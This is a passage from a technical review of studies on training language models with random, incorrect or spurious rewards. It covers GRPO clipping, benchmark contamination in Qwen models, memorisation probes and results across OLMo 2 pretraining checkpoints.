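Random rewards, given to each answer with a 50% chance, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Gains were similar when the chance was only 0.1%, though training took a different amount of time to reach them. At that rate, only about one question in each batch of 64 gives the model any signal.

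The five recipes differ in more than the reward. The incorrect-label recipe leaves out every question that the model usually gets right, so its training set is harder. Majority-vote labels come from the model itself, so a stronger base gets more accurate labels.

Each run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The grid apparently has one run per cell, so small differences between cells mean little. For example, the reported gain from the format reward was 19.8 points in Interconnects' account of an early draft, 16.4 in an abstract that Chandak and colleagues quote, and 13.8 in the June 2025 paper.

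Most of the rewards also helped the ordinary Qwen2.5 models, but random rewards were less reliable on small models. Outside the Qwen family, fewer rewards helped. OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0 and gained 15.5 points from correct rewards, but no more than 0.4 from any other. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained just over 7 points from correct rewards and from majority vote, and nothing from the rest.

In these scores, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by at least 15.1 on OLMo 2 7B. The interaction, which is the difference between those two gaps, is therefore at least 7.4 points. That is about twice its standard error, counting only the error from using 500 test questions. Information about which answers are correct therefore seems to matter more on OLMo 2.

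### Measuring from the untrained model or from random rewards

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the grid with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that selects questions on which the model's answers earn different rewards. It compared Qwen2.5-7B, a true base, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These are the MATH-500 scores.

| | Untrained | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
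| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |

Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 16.7 points and lowered Llama's by 5.7. The difference between these effects, an interaction of 22.4 points, is about five times its standard error, which doesn't account for variation between seeds.

But replacing random rewards with correct ones added 13.5 points on Qwen and 11.8 on Llama, an interaction of only 1.7 points. The gains are also nearly equal in log-odds, at 0.59 and 0.54. For this pair of models, almost all the interaction comes from the change between the untrained model and the model trained on random rewards.

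That makes Qwen's starting score very important, and 40.8 is probably too low. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.6 for the same base on the same test. From that starting point, random rewards would have lowered Qwen's score by 7.1 points, similar to Llama's loss of 5.7. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different test conditions, but random rewards may have done little more for Qwen2.5-7B than undo the effect of a bad prompt or answer format. The evidence for a real gain is stronger for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because some of its gain remains even when measured from the higher standardised score.

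The ICML 2026 version of "Spurious Rewards" (Shao et al.) recommends testing new methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. In the grid, a column of random-reward runs shows what training does on each base when the reward contains no information, so it is a better baseline than the untrained models' scores.

Random rewards may also improve Llama on some tasks. On the Operation puzzles in KOR-Bench, a test designed to need little prior knowledge, random rewards raised Llama's score from 60.4 to 69.2 and Qwen's from 27.2 to 53.6. Llama's gain is only suggestive because it is about twice its standard error.

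### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues read the models' answers to find out what training on uninformative rewards had changed. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output itself. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted an output of 10.816653826391969 and correctly answered 3√13.

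The model answered correctly 60.9% of the time when it used Python and 28.0% when it did not. (The first version of the paper also gives 35.0% for answers without Python, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4.) After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with Python rose to over 90%, a figure Shao and colleagues repeat in their February 2026 revision. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the net gain came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to Python.

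Something else could have caused both the higher score and the increased use of Python, so Shao and colleagues forced the models to use code without further training. They did this by making each answer begin with a sentence proposing to solve the problem in Python.

| Model | Answers with Python, ordinary prompt | MATH-500, ordinary prompt | MATH-500, forced Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4 | 64.4 |
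| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0% | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0% | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 98.0% | 21.4 | 18.6 |

The sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6, an interaction of 36.6 points. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" produced a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python in more than 99% of its answers within 20 training steps, and only the Qwen2.5-Math models clearly improved.

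Writing Python doesn't help every Qwen model. Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its answers but was right more often when it didn't (61.5% against 39.9%). Training with correct, majority-vote or incorrect-label rewards made it use less code, and 94% of its average gain came from questions where it switched from code to natural language. So two Qwen bases improved under the same rewards by changing their use of code in opposite directions, which the scores alone wouldn't show.

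Code reasoning doesn't explain all the gains from weak rewards. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but incorrect labels still raised its MATH-500 score by as much as before, and correct rewards still worked. On OLMo 2 7B SFT, the format and incorrect-label rewards lowered the score when used alone but raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when combined with the Python ban. So a weak reward that fails on one base may work after a small change that suits how the model tends to answer.

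These experiments are good evidence that the base models had different habits before reinforcement learning and that training strengthened some of them. They are weaker evidence about why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) disputes that explanation.

### Where the effect is small

Uninformative rewards helped much less on AIME 2025, a competition written after the knowledge cutoff of all the models. On AIME 2024, random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, rewards other than correct ones changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. On either competition, 4.5 points is little more than one question.

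Models that had already been through reinforcement learning improved very little under nearly all the rewards. We'd expect this if the earlier training had already strengthened the habits that spurious rewards strengthen. But correct rewards also did little for these models, so they may have had less to gain from such a short run.

The OLMo 2 result also needs a qualification, because the effect of random rewards can vary widely between seeds. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train a checkpoint from early in OLMo 2 7B's mid-training on its own stored answers. Its accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems started at 13.5%, rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, and reached 57.0% in the best run. The test and training method differed from those of Shao and colleagues, but one flat run on OLMo 2 isn't enough to conclude that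 random rewards never work on it.

All these training runs were short. Shao and colleagues claim that RLVR draws out existing abilities, but they limit this claim to the amounts of compute used in open-source projects. Lambert, a co-author, expects much larger runs to teach models new behaviour.

### Correct rewards on ten bases

Zeng and colleagues used only correct rewards, but on ten true base models, including two from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. They ran GRPO with the same training settings on every base, using about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. The last column shows the gain in average score across six mathematics tests.

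| Base | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Gain | Average gain, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.2 | 15.8 | +11.6 | +13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 23.0 | +9.4 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 19.4 | 39.6 | +20.2 | +17.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 43.6 | 70.6 | +27.0 | +22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.8 | 34.4 | +18.6 | +8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.6 | 59.0 | +29.4 | +17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6 | 78.2 | +13.6 | +14.9 |
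| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 63.6 | 80.2 | +16.6 | +22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.4 | 80.2 | +14.8 | +13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.6 | 82.4 | +13.8 | +16.0 |

Every base improved, and the Qwen bases gained about as much as the others, averaging 15.5 points over the six tests against 16.2. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.2 points less than Qwen2.5 7B, but in log-odds their gains were almost the same (0.64 and 0.68). When Wu and colleagues compared correct and random rewards, correct answers also helped Llama about as much as they helped Qwen.

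The size of each gain is less certain. Most of Mistral 7B's average gain came from GSM8K, where it rose from 21.2 to 75.0, and some of that may come from learning to stop and give an answer. Zeng and colleagues also used simpler prompts for some of the weaker bases, because complex ones made training unstable. Prompt choice could explain why Qwen2.5 1.5B starts at 29.6 in their tests but at 3.0 in Shao and colleagues' tests.

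Two of their findings show how a recipe designed for a strong base can fail on a weak one. Training failed when the problems were too hard for the base, as we'd expect if most groups contain no correct answer. Requiring a boxed answer also held back bases that were poor at following instructions, because the program penalised correct answers that weren't boxed.

As with code reasoning, similar gains could come with different changes in behaviour. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B already checked their work before reinforcement learning, and their habits changed little. Mistral Small 24B went from checking and backtracking in almost none of its answers to doing so in about half. This is harder to explain as training strengthening a common habit, although the model may have done it occasionally from the start.

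### Test-time and one-example training

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Unlike Shao and colleagues' majority-vote labels, these labels change as the model trains. *TTRL* (2025) introduced the method and tested it on Llama and DeepSeek models as well as Qwen. In one-example training, Wang and colleagues use correct rewards but repeat a single problem.

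Shao and colleagues tried both methods on their ten models. Both worked consistently on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, neither improved the other models.

For majority voting, the task may matter as much as the model family. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways for a label to be wrong. The model's most common answer may be incorrect, or the vote over a small sample may not pick the most common answer. More sampling fixes only the second problem. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

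Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On MATH-500, majority-vote rewards added 28.6 points on Qwen and 5.2 on Llama, nearly as much as correct rewards (30.2 and 6.1). On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the untrained models almost never solved, majority-vote rewards added only 1.3 points on Qwen and 0.7 on Llama, while correct rewards added 41.1 and 20.2. Majority voting therefore failed even on Qwen when the model's most common answer was wrong.

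The failures of one-example training outside Qwen are weaker evidence about pretraining, because Shao and colleagues used the same example for every model to save computing, although Wang and colleagues had suggested choosing a different one for each. Shao and colleagues also left out a loss term that Wang and colleagues used to encourage varied answers. With this set-up, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8 on MATH-500, whereas the version Wang and colleagues trained scored 71.2 in the same test. If the set-up can lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, it could easily hide a gain of a few points on Llama.

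## Why random rewards help some bases and not others

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points but did little for most models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations and calls the question open.

| Explanation | Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | GRPO's clipping step favours whatever the base already tends to write | The gain disappears without clipping, and only bases with useful habits benefit |
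| Contamination | Training brings out test answers that the base memorised | The gain disappears on questions the base can't have seen |
| Model strength | A model that is usually right loses less from wrong rewards | Strong models from any family can gain, with or without clipping |

These explanations can overlap. Clipping is one reason random rewards might push a model in a consistent direction, while contamination concerns what that push brings out.

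### How clipping could favour likely answers

Most of the Qwen answers that random rewards reinforce are correct, but that doesn't explain why the rewards help. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, so it pushes the model towards the rewarded answers and equally away from the others, most of which are also correct.

When a coin toss decides each reward, every answer in a group has the same expected advantage. That expected advantage must be zero, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Shao and colleagues show that the expected update is therefore also zero if there is no clipping.

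Clipping changes this. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the answers. Clipping cancels any further upward push from answers with positive advantages, but leaves the downward push from answers with negative ones. If the probability has fallen by more than 20%, only the upward push remains. With ρ as the ratio of the new probability to the old one, the average push on ρ is:

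- +μ if ρ < 1 − ε
- 0 if ρ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε
- −μ if ρ > 1 + ε

Here μ is the chance of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of a positive advantage.

Clipping pulls probabilities back towards their old values, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because no probability can exceed 1. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, clipping pushes it up when it falls below 0.68 but can never push it down, because it would first have to pass 1.02. If a token starts at 0.02, clipping pushes it down as soon as it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that the model therefore concentrates on what it already tends to write. In their runs, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it. They called this explanation a conjecture in June 2025 but made it their main one in their February 2026 revision.

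For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the favoured habit would be code reasoning, which usually goes with correct answers. OLMo 2 7B SFT also writes code in nearly all its answers, but it is right only 21% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't, so strengthening the habit wouldn't help. Repetition also matters. The Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama or OLMo 2 do, and rewarding any answer without obvious repetition improved only the Qwen2.5-Math models.

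### Training without the clip

Shao and colleagues removed clipping from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training in three ways: deleting it from the loss, enlarging each update to use a whole batch of answers, and collecting fewer answers per batch. The last two methods leave only one update per batch, so there is nothing to clip. Random rewards gave consistent gains with clipping and no meaningful gain on average without it.

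However, the runs without clipping are hard to interpret. When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, results varied greatly between seeds, and some runs reached high scores. The runs with one update per batch were more stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so their scores may have stayed flat because they trained less.

Chen et al. repeated the experiment with the same data, learning rate and batch size, and found nearly the opposite. Their model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the model can't be learning from clipping.

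The calculation is less decisive than it looks, because it compares absolute sizes. With random rewards, the ordinary signal's pushes average out to zero, while the effect of clipping is supposed to be consistent. Over n updates, random pushes add up to roughly √n times the size of one push, but consistent pushes add up to n times. A consistent push one seventeenth as large would therefore catch up after about 17², or roughly 300, updates, and a run of 300 steps with eight updates per step has 2,400. The true ratio could be much higher than 17, but the training runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation.

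Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that don't clip. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLOO and REBEL raised the score with correct rewards and left it flat with random ones. With random rewards, GRPO raised the score on one seed and lowered it on another. They also tested a simple choice between two options with equal average rewards, without a language model. GRPO came to favour whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start, as the clipping explanation predicts, while a plain policy gradient did not.

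| | Shao and colleagues | Chen et al. | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | MATH |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| GRPO with clipping | Consistent gains | Sometimes declines | Up on one seed, down on another |
| No clipping | No gain on average, wide spread | Often improves | Flat (RLOO and REBEL) |

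Oertell and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so their results may differ from the others only because of the settings. The disagreement between Shao and colleagues and Chen et al. is harder to explain. Chen et al. say that Shao and colleagues' prompt left out the instruction to box the answer, but Shao and colleagues' list of prompts includes it. Luck is a more likely reason. If unclipped runs can end with almost any result, a few seeds per condition could easily make clipping look helpful in one laboratory and harmful in another. To settle it, someone would need to run many seeds with and without clipping in the same code.

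Random rewards might also help on average without clipping. Even if the expected update is zero, the average score can change, because random changes can do more good than harm when the model starts in an unusually bad state. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be in such a state with its default prompt. Chen et al. prove a similar result for entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. They show that random rewards without clipping still change entropy on average, by an amount that depends on the square of the step size. With two options, entropy falls if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is above that.

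### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had been trained on the benchmark questions by giving each model the first part of a question and letting it continue. In one MATH-500 question, the task is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B was given only the opening words, before any mention of 2²⁴, and it wrote the rest of the question exactly and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

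These are the percentages of questions that each base completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 competition questions) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably could not do this without having trained on the questions. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. That is higher than the 49.4% Shao and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the *complete* questions with the default prompt. Random rewards also helped this base much less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, as we would expect if it had trained on the older questions.

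Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that applying the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of both Qwen bases. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from RLVR only brought it back to the base model's score without the template. Chandak and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by comparing published starting scores. Recovering from an unsuitable template doesn't require memorised answers, so contamination and the template may each explain part of the gain.

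### Arithmetic that no model has seen

To test contamination directly, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using between one and 20 operations. Answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. For correct rewards, the researchers therefore gave partial credit. If the model answers a and the right answer is b, the reward is:

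r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1)

In this formula, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 scores about 0.80 and an answer of 150 scores 0.25.

Two experiments, one with five-step problems and one with ten-step problems, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat its best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards made training unstable, with small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also needed correct rewards, but even with them it never beat its best of 16 attempts before training.

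Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two. Long decimal arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and Qwen's useful habits may not help with it. Their account of clipping also predicts that random rewards would fail on the arithmetic. They estimate that a typical token on the ten-step problems has a probability of about 0.5, so clipping acts only when that probability leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and has little effect. On MATH-500, they argue, memorisation makes the tokens of correct answers very likely, and clipping makes them likelier still. But those tokens could be just as likely because the model is good at the problems. A better test would use new competition questions that Qwen already answers about as well as those in MATH-500.

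Contamination is also unlikely to explain every gain from random rewards. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, an OLMo 2 checkpoint improved on average at synthetic arithmetic.

### Looking for memorised answers inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memory retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first tracked perplexity while the model trained on incorrect labels. Perplexity fell on the right answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text, including the question. On Llama and OLMo 2, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, formed at the expense of general language modelling. But perplexity on the right answers might also fall if the model had got better at finding them.

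Yan and colleagues then looked for where in the network the shortcut is. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which researchers think stores much of a model's factual knowledge. They took the model trained on spurious rewards and put the base's original MLP weights back into layers 18 to 20. They then tested it on MATH-500 questions that the base had answered wrongly and the trained model had answered correctly. They treat these questions as leaked. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. Restoring the MLP weights in layers 21 and 22 lowered accuracy by only 6 points. Neither change affected accuracy on LiveMathBench.

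Finally, they built an audit that halves the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a detector in that layer marks a question as probably memorised. The detector marked 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions and none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The intervention made the model fail on 19 of the 128 MATH-500 questions.

This is good evidence that some of the gains depend on a particular part of the network, but weaker evidence that this part stores memorised answers. Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked whenever training changes a wrong answer to a right one, which would include questions the model newly solved by writing code. Their selection also seems unreliable, because they chose MATH-500 questions that the base got wrong, yet it scored 78% on them when retested. Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy even more on MinervaMath, from 88% to 72%,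 although Qwen could almost never complete that test's questions when given the first 60% of their text.

Memorised answers could explain all 19 failures in the audit, but the other 109 gains survived. Memorisation could still account for more than 19 of the gains, since Yan and colleagues think the shortcut is spread over several layers. The small improvement on LiveMathBench came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute it to better formatting and abilities the base already had, rather than memorisation.

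### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen et al. offer an explanation that doesn't depend on clipping or contamination. Suppose a model writes 16 answers and 12 are correct. With accurate rewards, the group's mean reward is 0.75, so each correct answer's reward is 0.25 above the mean. Together, the correct answers get a push of 3 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). With n correct answers out of G, this push is n(G − n)/G.

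Random rewards go to some wrong answers and miss some correct ones. Chen et al. define the damage as the part of the push that the correct answers lose:

average damage = n(G − n)/G

variance of the damage = n(G − n)/(4G)

With G = 16, the average damage is 4 if 8 answers are correct, 3 if 12 are, and 0.94 if 15 are. Chen et al. argue that strong models are therefore more stable and more likely to improve.

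The formula supports the claim about stability but not the claim about improvement. The average damage equals the push that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards leave the correct answers with an average push of zero, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetrical, so a weak model with four correct answers out of 16 has the same damage as a strong one with 12. Chen et al. add that in stronger models more of the damage comes from unrewarded correct answers than from rewarded wrong ones, but this doesn't create a push towards correct answers either. Damage alone also can't explain why two checkpoints in Mao and colleagues' experiments gained differently from identical answers and rewards.

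Chen et al. used random rewards to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Llama 3.1 8B. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150. With clipping, the model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less. When trained on harder questions from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B improved steadily at first.

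Chen et al. say these results overturn the view that only contaminated Qwen models benefit. QwQ-32B is also a Qwen model, so their case rests on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which isn't a base model. Its gain may also come from the length limit. Chen et al. allowed 8,192 tokens per answer, and DeepSeek reported a score of 89.1 for the same model under its own conditions. The lower starting score in Chen et al. suggests that many answers were cut off, in which case the model could have gained 11 points just by writing shorter answers. Comparing its answer lengths before and after training would show whether it did. Contamination also remains possible, because Chen et al. describe this model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

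### A skill, a habit or memorised answers

If model strength explains the gains, pretraining had already given the base the skill to solve most of the questions, and random rewards should help any equally capable base, including on new questions. *Mirage or Method?* makes the related argument that results like these depend on how often the base can already solve the task when given several tries. So far, model strength is the least supported explanation of what random rewards do to base models.

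If clipping amplifies code reasoning, then pretraining supplied a habit that happens to be useful, and a prompt that triggers the habit should produce much of the gain without training. Shao and colleagues found this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where prompting the model to use Python added 15 points. Correct rewards seem to do more than amplify this habit. They increased the use of code at first, but after 150 steps the model used code in only 47% of its answers, down from 65% before training, and still scored higher than with random rewards.

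If contamination explains the gains, pretraining supplied the answers to the test, and a higher score isn't evidence that one base reasons better than another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data clearly included many MATH-500 questions, so memorisation probably contributes to its scores. The evidence doesn't show how much of the gain from random rewards comes from memorisation.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code may also be connected to its memory of benchmark questions. The model stopped using code when Shao and colleagues rewrote familiar benchmark questions with a different story. It may have learned to write code partly from worked solutions to questions like the originals.

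Researchers could test whether memory or the habit of writing code drives the gain by sorting the newly solved questions by whether the base can complete the question from its first 60% and whether training made the model switch to code. If memory drives the gain, the new successes should be concentrated among questions the base can complete, even where the model didn't switch. If the habit drives it, they should be concentrated where the model switched, including on questions it has never seen. Researchers should also try this outside the Qwen family, since Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

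## Applying one recipe to successive checkpoints of a pretraining run

Model families differ in too many ways to show why a reward works on one and fails on another. Using checkpoints from a single pretraining run as the rows of the grid removes most of these differences, because every row then has the same architecture, tokenizer and number of weights.

A later checkpoint still differs from an earlier one in several ways. It has seen more text, and possibly a different kind of text, because many developers finish with mid-training. It has also had more of its training at low learning rates, because developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on. Since the checkpoints share one history, even dozens of them count as a single base model in a claim about language models in general.

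### Correct and random rewards on 37 checkpoints

Mao and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Twenty-five came from main pretraining, which ended at about 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, and 12 came from mid-training on another 50 billion tokens. The researchers generated arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. Each run made 500 GRPO updates with LoRA, sampling four answers per question. Every checkpoint had four runs with correct rewards and eight with rewards assigned by coin toss.

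At the earliest checkpoints, neither correct nor random rewards helped. Later, only correct rewards did, and from mid-training onward random rewards sometimes helped too. These are the average gains at one checkpoint from each of these three stages.

| Checkpoint | Score before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens (end of main pretraining) | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 |
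| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 |

The third stage is much less reliable than the second. At the checkpoint in the last row, four of the eight random-reward runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. Over all 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards was only 3.7 points, and more than half of the 96 runs finished below their starting score. Still, 15 of the 96 finished at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 random-reward runs from main pretraining, so large gains became possible during mid-training but remained unlikely. Many gains also didn't last. Mao and colleagues tested the models every 100 steps, and 35 of the 96 runs reached 50% at some point, but only 15 finished there.

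A checkpoint can be ready for reinforcement learning on one task but not on another. On questions about where invented people live, correct rewards raised the score from 3.0% to about 97% after only 462 billion tokens of pretraining. At that checkpoint, the best arithmetic run reached 8.5%. On Python problems, correct rewards gave consistent gains only from mid-training onward. OLMo 3 7B went through the same three stages on arithmetic, but most of its large gains from random rewards came late in mid-training.

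The arrival of the second stage is fairly good evidence that the amount of pretraining matters, because the data stayed broadly the same. The third stage is harder to interpret because OLMo 2's mid-training included GSM8K's training problems and similar synthetic ones, and the learning-rate schedule changed at the same time. Familiarity with this type of problem could explain the change even if longer training had no effect. Running the same mid-training from several earlier checkpoints would help to separate these two explanations.

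### Two checkpoints with the same score

OLMo 2 scored 3.5% on arithmetic after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining. After reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the four runs from the earlier checkpoint scored 3.5%, 4.5%, 4.5% and 8.5%, while the four from the later one scored 16.5%, 19.5%, 33.5% and 55.0%. Checkpoints with the same score before reinforcement learning can therefore differ in ways that affect how well it works.

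This pair stands out partly because there were many checkpoints to choose from. The response to correct rewards also didn't rise smoothly, with the best runs at the next three checkpoints reaching 72.5%, 19.5% and 60.5%.

The two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% may also differ in ability. Base models often answer a question and then invent another one, and the scoring program can pick up a number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues re-scored the checkpoint from the end of main pretraining using only its output before the first new question, its score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. Measured from there, the gain from correct rewards would be about 40 points instead of 79.5, although the trained models' scores might change too. Similarly, the later of the two 3.5% checkpoints could already have been solving more problems but losing credit because of what it wrote after its answers.

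### Identical answers and identical rewards

When a later checkpoint gains more from the recipe, it may be a better learner, or it may have generated better training data for itself. Mao and colleagues separated these explanations with a 2×2 experiment on two checkpoints, one from the end of main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

In each of 16 repeats, both checkpoints wrote four answers to each of 500 questions. The researchers then trained each checkpoint on each set of answers, with the same coin-toss rewards and the same initial LoRA weights. The training had no clipping step, so clipping can't explain the gains. Each cell of the table shows the average gain, with the range of final scores in brackets.

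| Who wrote the answers | Main-pretraining checkpoint learns (starts at 2.5) | Mid-training checkpoint learns (starts at 13.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Main-pretraining checkpoint | +0.6 (0.5 to 9.5) | +4.5 (1.5 to 80.0) |
| Mid-training checkpoint | +2.9 (0.0 to 14.0) | +13.7 (10.5 to 57.0) |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. Its lead was 3.9 points with the answers from main pretraining and 10.8 points with its own. Its advantage as a learner, measured in points, was therefore 6.9 points larger with its own answers, and this difference is the interaction.

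Ratios give the opposite result. The mid-training checkpoint gained 7.5 times as much as the other checkpoint from the main-pretraining answers (4.5/0.6), but only 4.7 times as much from the mid-training answers (13.7/2.9). If the effects of the learner and the answers simply added up, the mid-training checkpoint would gain 6.8 points from the mid-training answers (4.5 + 2.9 − 0.6). If they multiplied, it would gain about 21.8. The actual gain of 13.7 lies between the two, so the interaction is positive when measured in points and negative when measured in ratios.

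The runs vary too much to establish an interaction on either scale. The 0.6-point gain has a standard error of about 0.6, so the ratio of 7.5 could easily have been 4 or 50. The interaction in points has a standard error of about 7, as large as the interaction. Leaving out the repeat that contains a single run that reached 80.0% would raise the interaction to 11.4 points. The difference was positive in 13 of the 16 repeats, which is suggestive, but Mao and colleagues had not planned to test it.

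Even the difference between the learners depends on the measure. Converting the average scores to log-odds shrinks the mid-training checkpoint's lead to about 0.1 with either set of answers. Only one of the six comparisons that Mao and colleagues planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With the main-pretraining answers, the mid-training checkpoint's score moved an average of 13.6 points up or down from its starting point, compared with 1.8 points for the other learner.

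Re-scoring the output only up to the first new question changes the results again. By this measure, random rewards lowered the main-pretraining checkpoint's score from 41.5% to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the answers, and raised the mid-training checkpoint's from 14.5% to 38.4% or 39.3%. This fits the idea that random changes help most when a model starts in an unusually bad state. The mid-training checkpoint put a marked final answer in 93.5% of its responses before training and in only about half of them afterwards, so it may have improved partly by dropping a format that suited it badly.

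A further experiment suggests that the instruction in the prompt matters more than the mathematics. Mao and colleagues took the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, and trained it with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, four of 32 runs gained more than 10 points and the best reached 68.5%, although the average across all 32 fell to 17.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, every run stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

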